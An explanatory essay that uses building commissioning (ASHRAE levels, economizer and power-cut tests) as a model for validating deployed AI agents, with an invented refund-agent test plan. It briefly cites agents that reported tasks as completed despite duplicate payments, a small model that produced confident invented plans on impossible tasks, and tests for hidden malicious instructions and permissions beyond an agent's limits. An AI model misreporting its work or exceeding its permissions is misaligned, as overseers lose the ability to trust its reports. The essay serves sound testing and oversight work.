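# Building commissioning as a model for validating deployed AI agents

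## What building commissioning is and why it might suit AI agents

Building commissioning is the practice of checking on site that a building's systems work together as the owner's written requirements specify. Engineers start from those requirements, follow the project through design and construction, test the installed equipment before handover, and often return later to test it again. The term comes from shipbuilding, where a commissioned ship has passed its trials and has a trained crew ready to sail it. The practice first developed for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) and now also covers lighting, security, fire safety and data centres.

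AI agents present a problem similar to the one building owners have long faced with chillers and fans. An AI agent is a language model given tools and permissions so that it can take actions over several steps, such as reading an invoice, looking up the supplier and entering the payment. The organisation that puts an agent to work, its deployer, usually buys the model from a developer who has already tested it, then connects it to accounts, data and software that the developer has never seen.

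### Why sound parts can make a faulty building

*HVAC Commissioning*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and cooling, attributes the need for commissioning to how construction is organised. Equipment has become more complex, trades have become more specialised, and each system interacts with more of the others. Owners often take the lowest bid, and designers work to narrower contracts than they once did. One firm may make a fan, a second hang it, a third wire it and a fourth write its control program. Even if all four do their jobs properly, the fan may still run at the wrong time.

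Some of the resulting faults are visible, such as an outdoor light sensor shown by BuildingGreen. It was meant to control a new facility's exterior and car-park lighting, but did not work properly because someone had sprayed paint on it. LEEDuser, a guidance site for green-building projects, mentions faults that can't be seen, including wrong fan power settings, misplaced sensors and errors in program code. Computers now control the equipment, so an inspector walking past it cannot tell whether the programming is right.

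A reversed sign is the clearest case of a fault between components, because none of the components is broken. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) describes how reversed polarity in a sensor channel can turn negative feedback into positive feedback. In a room cooled by a chilled-water valve, the controller should open the valve as the room warms. If it reads the sensor signal with the wrong sign, it closes the valve instead, so the room gets warmer and the controller closes the valve further. The sensor, controller and valve would each pass a bench test, because the fault is a mismatch between them.

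### From balancing air to a written standard

Early commissioning consisted of testing and balancing, in which technicians measured air and water flows and adjusted them until each space received the amount specified in the design. From the 1980s, saving energy gave owners another reason to pay for commissioning. It then expanded to other automated systems and, under the name "total building commissioning", to structure, shell and finishes.

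ASHRAE described the general process in Guideline 0 in 2005 and made it a minimum requirement in Standard 202, its first standard on commissioning, in October 2013. The reason, according to committee chair Gerald Kettler in ACHR News' *ASHRAE Publishes First Standard Focused on Commissioning Process* (2013), was that building systems depend on one another, so a deficiency in one can degrade the rest. The standard's 2018 edition, as reproduced in the Whole Building Design Guide, defines commissioning as a quality-focused process. Its purpose is to check and record that a building's systems satisfy the owner's project requirements, a written statement of what the owner needs, at every stage from planning and design to daily operation and upkeep.

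Standard 202 divides the process into thirteen steps, each of which must produce something, usually a document. Observation and testing is only one step. Earlier steps cover the requirements, the commissioning plan, the designers' account of how they will meet the requirements, and reviews of the design and of the equipment that contractors propose to buy. The steps alongside and after testing cover a log of problems and their resolution, a systems manual, staff training, a check near the end of the warranty and a final report. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *What is commissioning* likewise distinguishes commissioning from acceptance and functional testing. Those tests check equipment that contractors have already installed or started up, whereas commissioning guides the project toward that point.

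### The five levels of testing

ASHRAE's *Commissioning & Performance Validation* sets out the five levels of testing that data-centre builders use. A cooling unit for a server hall would go through them roughly as follows.

At Level 1, the factory test, the manufacturer checks that the unit meets the design before shipping it. Level 2 is a check, on arrival, that the right unit came and that the installers fitted it properly. Level 3, the pre-functional check, is to confirm that the unit and its subsystems are ready to operate, with power, pipework and control wiring connected. At Level 4, the functional test, engineers run the complete cooling system under a range of conditions and compare its performance with its specification. At Level 5, the integrated test, they run cooling, power and controls together and make something fail. For example, they might cut the mains supply and check whether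 the generators start, the pumps recover and the hall stays within its temperature limits.

The order of the checks matters. Eastern Kentucky University's *Building / Systems Commissioning and Testing* (2023), a construction specification, generally requires contractors to complete the pre-functional checks before formal functional testing starts, partly so that minor faults such as a loose connection do not waste everyone's time. Writing about AI data centres that owners want finished at record speed, ASHRAE accepts rough test documents written in the field but still treats their review as a hold-point, so work should not move on just because someone says a test is complete. Performance data recorded at Levels 4 and 5 also give operators a baseline for checking later, say after a year, whether the plant still behaves as it did when it passed.

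The clearest division in the sequence is between factory tests and site tests. *Factory Acceptance Testing 101*, by the control-systems engineering firm DMC, defines the factory test as one that engineers can perform without the systems found only at the customer's facility. The site test is the first chance to include those systems, so engineers often repeat factory tests there.

### Commissioning late, and commissioning again

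Commissioning an existing building, rather than a new one, has its own terms, and sources use them differently. The Whole Building Design Guide uses "retro-commissioning" only for existing buildings that have never been commissioned. ASHRAE's handbook chapter uses it for any existing building, though usually the building has not been commissioned before. "Recommissioning" means commissioning a building again. The reason may be a change of use or ownership, operating problems, or a date set in the maintenance plan.

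In monitoring-based commissioning, engineers rely less on manual tests and mainly use software to search for faults in data from meters and the building's automation system. When that work continues for as long as the building operates, the trade calls it ongoing commissioning.

The law can require much less than the term "commissioning" covers. Energy Code Ace's *Building Commissioning Guide* explains that California's energy code requires only a design review for new buildings with less than 10,000 square feet of non-residential space, and fuller commissioning above that size. The code exempts additions and alterations, and it does not require retro-commissioning of existing buildings, so an owner can comply when a building opens and never test it again.

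### An agent is also an installation

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), tools and an environment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components, including memory, access controls and logging. A comparison with buildings needs only six parts: model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and surrounding systems.

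Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses shows how these parts fit together. The model reads the photographed receipts and plans the steps. Its instructions may be to flag any expense over $100. Its tools connect it to email and the expense software, and its permissions determine whether it can submit a claim or only draft one. Its memory keeps information from earlier work. The surrounding systems include the expense software that rejects a hotel bill above the nightly cap, the shared drive that holds the policy, and the people who approve claims.

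The developer makes the model, and the deployer, or a firm it hires, decides most of the rest. Anthropic states that an agent's behaviour depends on all the layers together, so a well-trained model can still go wrong because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. A model developer has some interest in saying this, because it moves part of the responsibility to customers, but academic work supports the same view. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, argues that failures often arise from interactions among planning, memory, tools, users and other agents, so evidence that each component works does not show that the whole system works. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds that a change to the prompts, tools or execution logic can alter what the agent does, which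 means an installation can change while the model stays the same.

The reversed sensor has an equivalent in AI agents. Suppose an accounting tool reports what a customer owes as a positive number, but the agent's instructions treat positive numbers as credit. The model's reasoning and the tool's figure are both correct, but the agent refunds a customer who owes money.

A developer's benchmark could not catch that. A benchmark runs a model on a fixed set of tasks in an environment built by the developer or the benchmark's author, so it resembles the factory test at Level 1. It is arguably a weaker check, because a factory test compares the equipment with requirements the buyer and seller agreed on, whereas the benchmark's author chose its tasks with no particular deployer in mind. A high score is good evidence that a model can handle expense claims, but it gives no evidence about whether this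 company's expense software will let the agent submit a claim in somebody else's name.

### What the comparison would have to add

No standards body or named author is known to have proposed building commissioning as a model for validating AI agents. In the building trade, a "commissioning agent" is still a person, though vendors such as CxPlanner sell AI agents that draft commissioning plans and check equipment submittals against specifications. İşcan's study also used AI to do the commissioning. A small language model read requirements and proposed which sensor quantity and sign to use, and a separate rule-based gate released or rejected each proposal. On 22 tasks that had no valid answer, the model produced a confident, invented plan 21 times, and the gate rejected every one. In later trials outside the main benchmark, the gate released one wrong plan among 146. The result supports separating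 the release decision from the system that produced the work, as commissioning does, but İşcan tested only text and did not assess deployed agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) sets out a related but separate scheme, a profile for authorising agents that runs from design and assessment through deployment to monitoring. Commissioning for agents remains an analogy with no track record of its own.

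The commissioning analogy is useful only if it adds something for deployers to do that ordinary software testing does not already prescribe. That condition is fairly hard to meet, because existing guidance already covers a lot. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers a checklist that includes recording every step the agent takes, setting acceptance criteria, running complete workflows in a staging environment (a copy of the live systems), and arranging human review and rollback. *System Acceptance Testing*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends test suites that probe for invented answers and for malicious instructions hidden in the input. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), from BMW and Amazon Web Services, adapts regression testing, which means rerunning old tests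 after each change.

Set beside the five levels, existing practice looks uneven. The middle column below is conjecture.

| Level | Possible counterpart for an agent | Existing software practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Factory test | The developer's benchmarks and safety tests | Routine among developers |
| 2. Delivery and installation | Confirming that the approved model version, instructions and tools are the ones in place | Version and configuration control cover much of this |
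| 3. Pre-functional check | Confirming that each tool responds, permissions are no wider than intended and logs work | Tool tests and logging cover much of this |
| 4. Functional test | Putting the installed agent into each specified condition and comparing its actions with the written rule | Common advice, usually for a staging copy |
| 5. Integrated test | Making a connected system fail and watching how the agent, other software and staff respond | Known techniques, little used on agents |

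Level 5 leaves the most room for improvement. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests dealt with security, performance, resilience and similar qualities, and most of those concerned security. Engineers have injected faults into conventional software for decades, but agent frameworks rarely let them simulate a tool that times out or a service that becomes unavailable. Large companies may do better in their private testing than these open-source projects do.

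Another difference is where the testing happens. Kohl and colleagues replace the model's responses with fixed stand-ins so that a test gives the same result each time. This finds broken code with little effort, but it cannot show how the real model will handle the real tool. Commissioning engineers test the installation itself. A new building is normally empty when they cut the power, though, while a company's accounts are already in use when an agent is installed, so a test payment there moves real money. In this respect, installing an agent is more like replacing the boiler in an occupied hospital. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's old configuration does not undo irreversible external effects. It suggests that agents able to change records may need human approval for their actions or a period of shadow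 operation, in which the agent works on real inputs but its proposed actions are only recorded.

Commissioning also assigns responsibility for testing. Under APPA's *The Building Commissioning Process*, written for managers of educational buildings, commissioning includes verifying that someone takes responsibility for running tests and accepting the results, even when the tests fall outside the commissioning scope. ASHRAE adds that the person leading the work should be independent of the designers and contractors. The checklist from Huo and colleagues covers whether an organisation has done each task, but does not specify who, outside the team that built the agent, should check the answers.

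## Written requirements to test against

A commissioning test compares a system's behavior with requirements written beforehand, so vague or mistaken requirements make for a poor test. Building commissioning uses four documents. The first, the owner's project requirements, states what the owner wants. The basis of design then explains how the designer plans to meet those requirements. The sequence of operation specifies what the control system should do in each condition, and the test procedure specifies how to create each condition and which response counts as a pass.

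### From a comfortable office to a damper position

Suppose an owner wants comfortable offices at low energy cost. GSA (2020), which runs workplaces for 1.1 million US federal employees, treats the owner's project requirements as the basis for every later decision about design, construction, acceptance and operation. GSA staff and the agency that will occupy the building write these requirements together in layman's terms. Under "comfort", GSA suggests recording past complaints, such as glare or uneven air distribution. APPA also expects measurable performance criteria, so this owner might ask for 70–75°F in every office during working hours and energy use a fifth lower than in the old building.

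The architect or engineer responds to the owner's requirements with the basis of design, written in technical terms. One way to save energy is an air-side economizer, which uses ducts and dampers (movable flaps) to cool the building with outdoor air. When outdoor air is cooler than the air returning from the rooms, the unit can take in more of it and run the chiller less. The outdoor, return and exhaust dampers move together to mix the air streams until the supply air reaches the right temperature, according to PNNL, a US national laboratory. At GSA, the commissioning provider reviews both documents during design, because changes cost less then than after installation begins.

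The sequence of operation states the designer's choice in numbers. *Keeping Cool with Outdoor Air Airside Economizers*, from ACHR News, gives 55–75°F as an example of mild weather. In that range, the outdoor damper stays fully open and mechanical cooling makes up the shortfall, until outdoor conditions reach a "high limit". One line of this owner's sequence might read, "When the outdoor air is above 75°F, return the outdoor damper to its minimum position." A complete rule needs more detail. In a version coded for OpenModelica, an open-source simulation tool, the economizer also shuts off immediately if the supply fan stops or freeze protection starts. The return damper then opens fully before the outdoor damper closes, to prevent pressure swings.

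The test comes at the end of the chain. The California Energy Commission's *Air Economizer Controls* (2020) requires the tester to simulate a demand for cooling large enough to drive the economizer fully open. The outdoor damper must then be 100% open and the return damper 100% closed. Next the tester disables the economizer while the demand continues, and the outdoor damper must close to its minimum. When the tester turns the unit off, the outdoor damper must close completely. The high limit is checked only by inspecting the settings beforehand. A test written for this owner could go further by feeding the controller a false outdoor reading of 76°F and watching the damper.

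Errors in these settings are common. ETCC's *Code Readiness RTU/Economizer Analysis and Field Assessment* found economizer programming errors in 17 of the 26 rooftop units inspected. Some had setpoints that violated the energy code, and others had a minimum damper position of fully closed, which would shut out fresh air. Installation and commissioning errors that nobody fixed at the start were still there a year later.

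A damper can work as specified while the desk by the south window may still be too hot. According to Energy Code Ace's *Functional Performance Testing*, tests should establish that systems operate according to the owner's requirements and the basis of design as well as the plans and specifications. A tester who checks only the plans and specifications can miss a mistake made in an earlier document.

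### Guideline 36 and tests that others can reuse

For most of the trade's history, engineers wrote new control logic for each building and programmers interpreted it. ASHRAE's Guideline 36, first published in 2018, offers standard control sequences for common heating and cooling equipment, written in plain English with logic diagrams. According to ACHR News' *Improve Efficiency, Quality, and Comfort with ASHRAE Guideline 36*, the guideline's committee expected engineers to copy sequences straight from it, manufacturers to build and test them, contractors to install proven versions, and commissioning agents to run standard tests.

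A team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote some of those tests. *Commissioning ASHRAE High-Performance Sequences of Operation* (Milesi Ferretti, Galler and colleagues, 2019) describes ten scripts for normal operation and fifteen for faults. Most of the scripts write values into a controller, wait, and read the response, while some only take readings. The team ran some of them on real controllers connected to a simulated six-zone office. In one test, they raised the target temperature of the supply air by 5°F three times, at twenty-minute intervals, then lowered it the same way. The air temperature came within 0.6°F of the target at each step.

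Another script found a fault that a check of the settings would have missed. Guideline 36 requires the controller to adjust the target air pressure in the main duct every two minutes. If no room needs more air, the target should fall by 12.4 pascals. If rooms need more, it should rise by 14.9 pascals, with larger steps for extra requests up to a maximum of 32.3. The controller changed the target by 15.5 pascals in both directions, and it responded to only one extra request when there were four. Someone had entered the right parameters, but the researchers suspect that a fixed value inside the program overrode them. The freeze protection also did not respond as the guideline prescribes, because the control program came from an earlier research project and lacked that part.

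A script like this works in any building that follows the standard sequence, because the correct response is the same everywhere. With custom logic, an engineer has to work out the correct response before testing for it. NIST's *Commissioning Building Systems for Improved Performance and Cybersecurity* reports that the agency is still developing a library of automated tests tied to Guideline 36 and plans field trials with a commissioning firm and a college. ETCC's *Automated Guideline 36 Validation* reports that manufacturers' ready-made versions of the standard sequences were frequently inconsistent in early field use, and that buyers have no objective way to check them. Test scripts can contain mistakes too, so the developers of an open-source program listed by OSTI, the US energy department's research archive, are adding a way to check that scripts test the intended logic.

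The *Engineered Systems News* column *Commissioning* (2010) recommends libraries of old test procedures as a source of ideas, but warns that "they are all wrong when it comes to the next project". Unless two systems have identical designs and programs, each needs its own procedure.

That was eight years before Guideline 36, but the objection still applies. In *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*, Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues collected results from 17 sites that had reprogrammed their controls based on the guideline. The median reported saving was 18% of the energy used for heating, cooling and fans, though the researchers did not verify the savings independently. Fifteen sites had adopted the pressure rule, twelve a similar rule for temperature, and only three the economizer rule. Five of the fifteen used a variant of the pressure rule with several step sizes. A standard script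 written for the usual steps could fail those five even if their controllers were working as their engineers intended. The sensible compromise is probably to reuse a test's structure and rewrite its values, device addresses and feature list to match each site.

An error in a standard can also spread to the buildings that follow it. ASHRAE (2024) corrected a Guideline 36 sequence that kept the return damper of one type of air-handling unit shut in every mode except "occupied". With no air coming back from the rooms, the unit ran entirely on outdoor air, even while warming an empty building on a winter morning. A controller that followed the sequence exactly would have passed any test against it. To catch the problem, someone had to compare the sequence with the owner's wish for low energy bills.

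### The same chain for an agent

No standards body is known to have published an equivalent of Guideline 36 for agents, so the following example and its figures are invented. The owner's requirement is that a shop's agent settle refund requests quickly without giving money away. In the basis of design, the shop's engineers explain that a language model will read each message, look up the order with one tool and issue small refunds with another, while staff decide the large ones. A set of written rules serves as the sequence of operation, and each rule needs a test.

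| Type of rule | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Look up orders; refund the card that paid | Request a valid refund and check the payment record |
| Forbidden actions | Changing a customer's card or address | Ask for the change, first politely and then insistently; the customer record must stay the same |
| Spending limits | $200 per order and $5,000 per day | Request $200, then $201; then send enough small requests to pass the daily limit |
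| Cases for a person | Missing order, reported injury, suspected fraud | Submit one of each; the agent must pay nothing and put the case in the staff queue |
| Acceptable errors | Clumsy wording in 1 reply in 50; wrong amount in 1 refund in 1,000; no payments to the wrong person | Count each type separately over many runs |
| Conditions of use | Messages in English, an approved model version, staff on duty | Break each condition; the agent must stop taking cases |

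Each type of error needs its own limit because an overall accuracy score counts a clumsy sentence the same as a payment to a stranger. An agent could score 99.9% and still send someone's money to the wrong account every week. The strictest limits are also the hardest to demonstrate, since finding rare errors takes many test runs.

The columnist's advice on testing building systems also applies to agents. "The system performs per specification requirements" is not an objective criterion, because two people watching the same test can disagree about whether it passed. "The agent handles refunds appropriately" has the same flaw. For a valve, the columnist wants the tester to confirm that the control signal changes and then see the valve physically open. An agent's message that it has issued a refund is equivalent only to the control signal, so the tester should also check the payment record for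 the refund.

The rules also have to be testable. In the first NIST trials, the controller ignored the values that the test scripts wrote to it because its program read internal variables instead. The researchers had to change the program before they could test it. A refund agent that reads the date directly from the server's clock would cause the same problem, because testers checking a 30-day return rule couldn't simulate day 31. Deployers would do better to plan for such problems while writing the requirements than to discover them during testing.

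Some of these tests could be reused. Many agents will have a spending limit, a handover rule and a tool that sometimes fails, so a test of a $200 limit in one company could become a test of a $50 limit in another. The list of cases that an agent must hand over to a person will vary much more between companies.

### What recent proposals ask for

The checklist from Huo and colleagues already includes acceptance criteria, which they describe as business requirements translated into measurable assertions about correct function, safety and compliance. Unlike a damper, an agent can respond differently to the same request on different runs, and several of the responses may be acceptable. Huo and colleagues therefore advise deployers to set criteria for the spread of results over many runs or for properties of the "trajectory", the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations. For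 example, one criterion might be that the refund agent always looks up the order before it pays. They also advise deployers to sort decisions into those a person reviews beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards and those the agent makes alone.

In May 2026, researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore to discuss AI safety and made "validated deployment" one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, the criteria for releasing an agent should depend on its autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work. The criteria should also cover updates and withdrawal. The deployer decides how much autonomy to grant and the conditions for expanding or restricting it. For instance, the shop might start with a $50 limit and raise it to $200 after three months without a serious error. The principle includes no thresholds, and the participants acknowledged that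 testing and deployment have fewer established practices than other stages of an agent's life.

Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, make the strongest case for writing requirements for each application. They doubt that a model's general performance, however good, can validate a particular company's use of it. One reason is that errors compound. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each of four steps gets all four right only 66% of the time. This argument weakens as models improve, since at 99.9% per step the figure is above 99%. Their other reason is more durable. The developer trained the model without access to the company's private goals and circumstances, so even a better model won't have the company's refund policy unless someone supplies it. Benthall and Clark both work at Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in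 validation, but their argument does not depend on it.

Before building anything, the designers check the requirements themselves by assuming that the agent will achieve every stated objective and looking for perverse results. An agent told only to close refund requests quickly could succeed by approving them all or refusing them all. The same exercise might have caught ASHRAE's mistake, because anyone who imagined a unit following that sequence on a January morning would have seen it heating outdoor air for an empty building.

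Benthall and Clark also note the irony that once a company has specified its goals well, it may be able to do much of the work with a smaller, more predictable program instead of a large language model.

### Cases nobody listed

The comparison with buildings is weak here because the shop buys an agent partly to handle refund requests that are not on any list. If it could write down the right response to every request, it could give the list to a programmer instead.

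An air-handling unit deals with far fewer situations than an AI agent serving customers. Milesi Ferretti and colleagues list five operating states for the type they tested, from heating to full mechanical cooling, along with fifteen fault conditions. The fifth state, "unknown or dehumidification", is partly a catch-all for readings that fit none of the others. A customer, by contrast, might write that her late husband ordered a coat as a present, that half the refund should go to his estate, and that their son would like the rest as store credit. No rule covers this request, and two experienced clerks might settle it differently, so the tester has no agreed answer to compare with the agent's.

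A defender of written requirements can reply that the shop can rule out the worst answers without knowing the best one. Freeze protection in buildings works this way. In the response that the NIST team tested for, the fans stop and the outdoor damper closes, whatever made the air so cold. Likewise, if the payment software rejects every refund above $200, the limit holds for the widow's coat and for any other story. Engineers put similar limits around controllers that learn. A limit in the payment software is also easier to verify than one in the agent's instructions, which the model has to interpret correctly each time.

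This reply holds for limits, but limits are only part of what the shop wants. An agent could stay within a spending limit while refusing every refund, or while paying $199 to anyone who makes an emotional appeal. Limits on single actions also miss harmful combinations. Someone who splits a large claim into ten small ones may stay under the limit for each order, and the limit on the daily total will stop the fraud only if it is low enough.

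Escalation rules are harder to verify than spending limits because some of them depend on the agent's judgement. Software can detect a missing order or an amount above $200, but a rule to escalate "suspected fraud" works only if the agent suspects it. If the agent mistakes an unusual case for a routine one, it won't hand the case over, and nobody will notice that the rule failed. If the shop told the agent to escalate whenever it had any doubt, staff might receive most of the requests and the agent would save little work. The requirements therefore need to limit unnecessary handovers as well as missed ones.

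The shop can reduce the gap by testing with old requests. It could take several hundred from its files, including the strange ones, have experienced staff agree on a range of acceptable outcomes for each, and see how often the agent's decision falls within that range. This would give a fair estimate of how the agent handles requests like those already received, but much less assurance about a new kind of request. Huo and colleagues report no widely accepted standard for deciding when a set of agent tests covers enough.

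## Functional tests on site, from single functions to whole-system failures

A functional performance test checks the installed equipment against the sequence of operation, one rule at a time. Energy Code Ace lists eleven parts that a written procedure should have, including instructions, pass criteria, checks to finish beforehand, risks to people and equipment, the source of each rule, steps for returning everything to its original state, and a list of deficiencies. The tests should cover overrides, alarms, safety cut-outs, shutdown and loss of power as well as normal operation.

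### A false temperature for an air-handling unit

The economizer in the previous section returns its outdoor damper to a minimum position above 75°F. If the tester arrives on a 90°F afternoon in July, the damper will already be at that minimum, so the tester has to simulate cooler weather to check that it opens.

The contractor first uses a checklist to confirm that the sensors, dampers and controls are in place and working. The Building Commissioning Association's *New Construction Building Commissioning Best Practices* recommends giving contractors the test procedure early and having them run it on their own before the formal test. According to Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.4 Air Economizer Controls Acceptance*, freeze protection and other safety cut-outs must also work by then. The tester records the starting conditions and switches off demand-controlled ventilation, which adjusts the fresh-air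 supply to the number of people inside and could move the damper during the test.

With no demand for cooling, the outdoor damper should be at its minimum position and the cooling valve closed. The tester uses the building automation system to override the outdoor temperature reading to 60°F, then lowers the target room temperature so that the unit has to cool. The outdoor damper should open fully while the return damper closes, and the cooling valve should stay shut until both dampers reach those positions. Because dampers can be slow, Energy Code Ace's *DDC Controls* allows the unit to pass if the valve starts to move a little early, provided the controller commanded the outdoor damper to 100% before it called for mechanical cooling.

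The tester then reverses the condition by changing the false reading to 76°F. The third row of the table comes from the California Energy Commission's *Appendix NA7* (2020), which also requires the tester to simulate a demand for heating.

| Condition the tester creates | Outdoor damper | Return damper | Cooling valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of 60°F, demand for cooling | Fully open | Closed | Opens only after the outdoor damper is fully open |
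| Reading of 76°F, demand for cooling | Minimum | Open | Open |
| Reading of 60°F, demand for heating | Minimum | Open | Closed |

A damper position on a screen may be only the controller's command. PNNL gives a formula for working out how much outdoor air is really entering, from the temperatures of the outdoor air, the return air and the mixture of the two:

outdoor-air fraction = (mixed − return) ÷ (outdoor − return)

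If the return air is at 75°F and the damper is fully open, the mixed air will be at 90°F and the outdoor-air fraction will be 100%. If the linkage has slipped and the damper is still at 20%, the mixed air will be at 78°F, because it will have warmed by 3 of the 15 degrees between the return and outdoor temperatures. The calculation has to use the real outdoor temperature of 90°F, read from a separate thermometer, because the controller's own reading is false.

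At the end, the tester removes every override and checks that the outdoor reading has returned to 90°F. Forgetting this step can be expensive. BetterBricks' *SEM SOP Economizer Cooling* warns that a failed outdoor sensor may keep the economizer at its minimum position permanently, and a leftover reading of 76°F would do the same. The chiller would then do all the cooling and keep the rooms comfortable, so nobody would complain. If the unit fails any step, the contractor repairs it and the team repeats the test until it accepts the result.

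Writing a number into the controller bypasses the outdoor sensor, so the unit could pass even if the sensor is broken. A July test also can't show whether outdoor air alone will keep the offices cool in October, which is why the Building Commissioning Association has teams defer some tests to the right season. The California Energy Commission's *Air Economizer Controls and Exhaust Air Heat Recovery* allows half an hour to two hours for the test and cautions that coils may freeze if someone opens the damper fully in sub-zero weather.

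California doesn't always require a functional test on site. Energy Code Ace's *Test Procedure* explains that an economizer installed and certified by its manufacturer needs only an inspection on site, because the functional test is done at the factory. The California Energy Commission's *Air Economizer Certification Guidance* (2020) describes a factory test that starts with simulated temperatures of 45°F outdoors and 75°F for the return air, then raises the outdoor value until the damper settles below half open with no mechanical cooling. Factory testing is reasonable for a self-contained unit that ships with its controls already set. It suits an AI agent less well, because so much of the agent's assembly happens after the model leaves the developer.

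### Letting software run the tests

A large building can have hundreds of small units, and testing them all by hand takes too long. Frank and DuMez (2023), in *Maximizing Efficiency and Quality*, put the usual sample at 10–20% of units. They describe software that tests every unit. It writes new targets into the building automation system on a schedule, for example at two in the morning, and checks the resulting readings against programmed rules. At an airport concourse, it tested 160 pieces of heating and ventilation equipment. In a new laboratory, it found a fan unit that failed to cool, fans that never switched off, and airflow settings that did not match the design.

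Portland Energy Conservation, Inc. and Battelle's *Methods for Automated and Continuous Commissioning of Building Systems* (2003) compared active testing with monitoring and set out decision trees for finding economizer faults. More recently, according to CxEnergy's *Delivering the Next Generation of Cx Services via EMIS-based Automated Functional Testing*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and an industry partner have divided automated functional testing into stages, using group tests to screen for problem equipment and then individual tests to look for the cause. Some are open-loop tests of a component, in which the software might command a damper to move and check that it did. Others are closed-loop tests of a system, in which the software might change a target temperature and leave the controller to reach it.

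Automated tests are easy to repeat. After a repair, or a year later, the same script can run again on every unit and record the readings behind each pass. But the software can test only what it can read and write. In the laboratory, Frank and DuMez had trouble writing values to other manufacturers' devices and releasing them afterwards. Faults in the central air supply made results from the rooms unreliable. Inconsistent sensor names also caused problems, since controllers at the same institution called one kind of temperature sensor "SAT", "DA Temp" and "DUCT_TEMP". If someone writes a rule wrongly, the software will misjudge all 160 units instead of one.

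Agent developers already automate most of their tests, so they have little to learn here about speed, but they could learn from the contracts. Frank and DuMez want the owner to require automated testing from every bidder and to specify in advance which values the software may write. Before buying an agent, a deployer could likewise require that testers be able to delay a tool's response, change the date the agent sees, and read the complete log.

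### Cutting the power

The fifth and last level is the integrated systems test. The Building Commissioning Association's specification covers control during power loss, power restoration and fire alarms. In a server hall, the test might go as follows.

Staff agree on the temperature at which they will abandon the test, then open the main breaker to cut mains power. Batteries power the servers while the generators start, which they have perhaps ten seconds to do before switches transfer the load to them. Pumps and fans restart, then the chillers, and the hall warms up until cold water flows again. Meanwhile, an alarm should reach the operator on duty. When someone closes the breaker, everything has to return to mains power without a second interruption.

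The hall could overheat even if each of these machines passed its own test. A chiller often waits several minutes before restarting, to protect its compressor. If the wait is five minutes and the hall reaches its temperature limit in four, the servers shut down even though they and the chiller meet their specifications. Three pumps that each restart correctly on their own may together draw more starting current than the generator can supply. The alarm may fail only in a power cut, because its network switch has no battery. Tests of single units miss these faults because everything else is kept running normally.

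Software has faults of the same kind. *LLM4LLM* (2026), a paper on AI-written code for the chips that run language models, describes a program that read memory outside its assigned area. The program passed when tested alone, where the memory was fresh, but failed once engineers inserted it into the full model.

The tests also cover the operators. ASHRAE regards the last two levels of data-centre testing as typically their best opportunity to watch equipment respond to failures and to try out their written procedures without significant risk. After the hall opens, trying out those procedures could disrupt customers' servers.

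### A refund agent with a $100 limit

The shop in the previous section can use the same method for its agent. In this version, the agent may refund up to $100 on an order and must send anything larger to staff. The procedure is an illustration, but researchers have measured several of the faults it tests for.

**Credentials and permissions.** This is the pre-functional check. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, distinguishes an agent's nominal autonomy, which is what its normal workflow permits, from its effective autonomy, which is what it could plausibly reach with its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed. To find the effective autonomy, the tester uses the agent's credentials to send a $101 refund straight to the payment system. If the payment goes through, the $100 limit exists only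 in the agent's instructions. The tester also tries to change a customer's card, then withdraws the credentials and tries an ordinary refund. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reports a test of that last kind on software that carries out agents' actions. A version that allowed actions by default carried out all 100 actions that had invalid authority, while a version that blocked them by default carried out none.

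The tester places two orders, one for $99 and one for $101, records the state of the payment ledger, and writes to the agent as a dissatisfied customer. The ledger should then show one payment of $99 to the original card. It should show no payment for the $101 order, and that case should be in the staff queue. An order for exactly $100 tests how the programmer interpreted "up to". The tester should also ask for $99 back on the $101 order, because the agent might offer this itself to be helpful, and the written rules may not say whether it is allowed.

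Functional tests should check a record of what each service did, because the agent's own report can miss errors. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing and email, and graded them on such a record. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate action, the agent reported the task as completed. The agents weren't necessarily hiding the duplicates, since in most cases they had no sign that one existed.

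**A tool that times out.** The tester places a small program between the agent and the payment system and has it withhold the confirmation of a $60 refund. The agent sees only that the request timed out. There are three possibilities, and the tester should try each of them:

- The payment system never received the request, so the agent should send it again.
- The payment went through and the confirmation got lost, so the agent should leave it alone.
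- The request is still on its way and will go through later.

Good models handle the first two. In Li's tests, the six strongest models almost always checked what had happened before trying again, and they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs where the confirmation had been lost after a timeout. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and sent the request again.

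Li proves that more careful checking cannot solve this. Suppose an agent always resends within ten minutes if it finds no payment, as it must to finish the job when the first request is lost. If the first request is instead delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same answer as if it had been lost, so the agent resends and both payments go through. Waiting longer helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, forcing the agent to wait two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged up to two hours, a one-hour wait gave the right result in only 84%.

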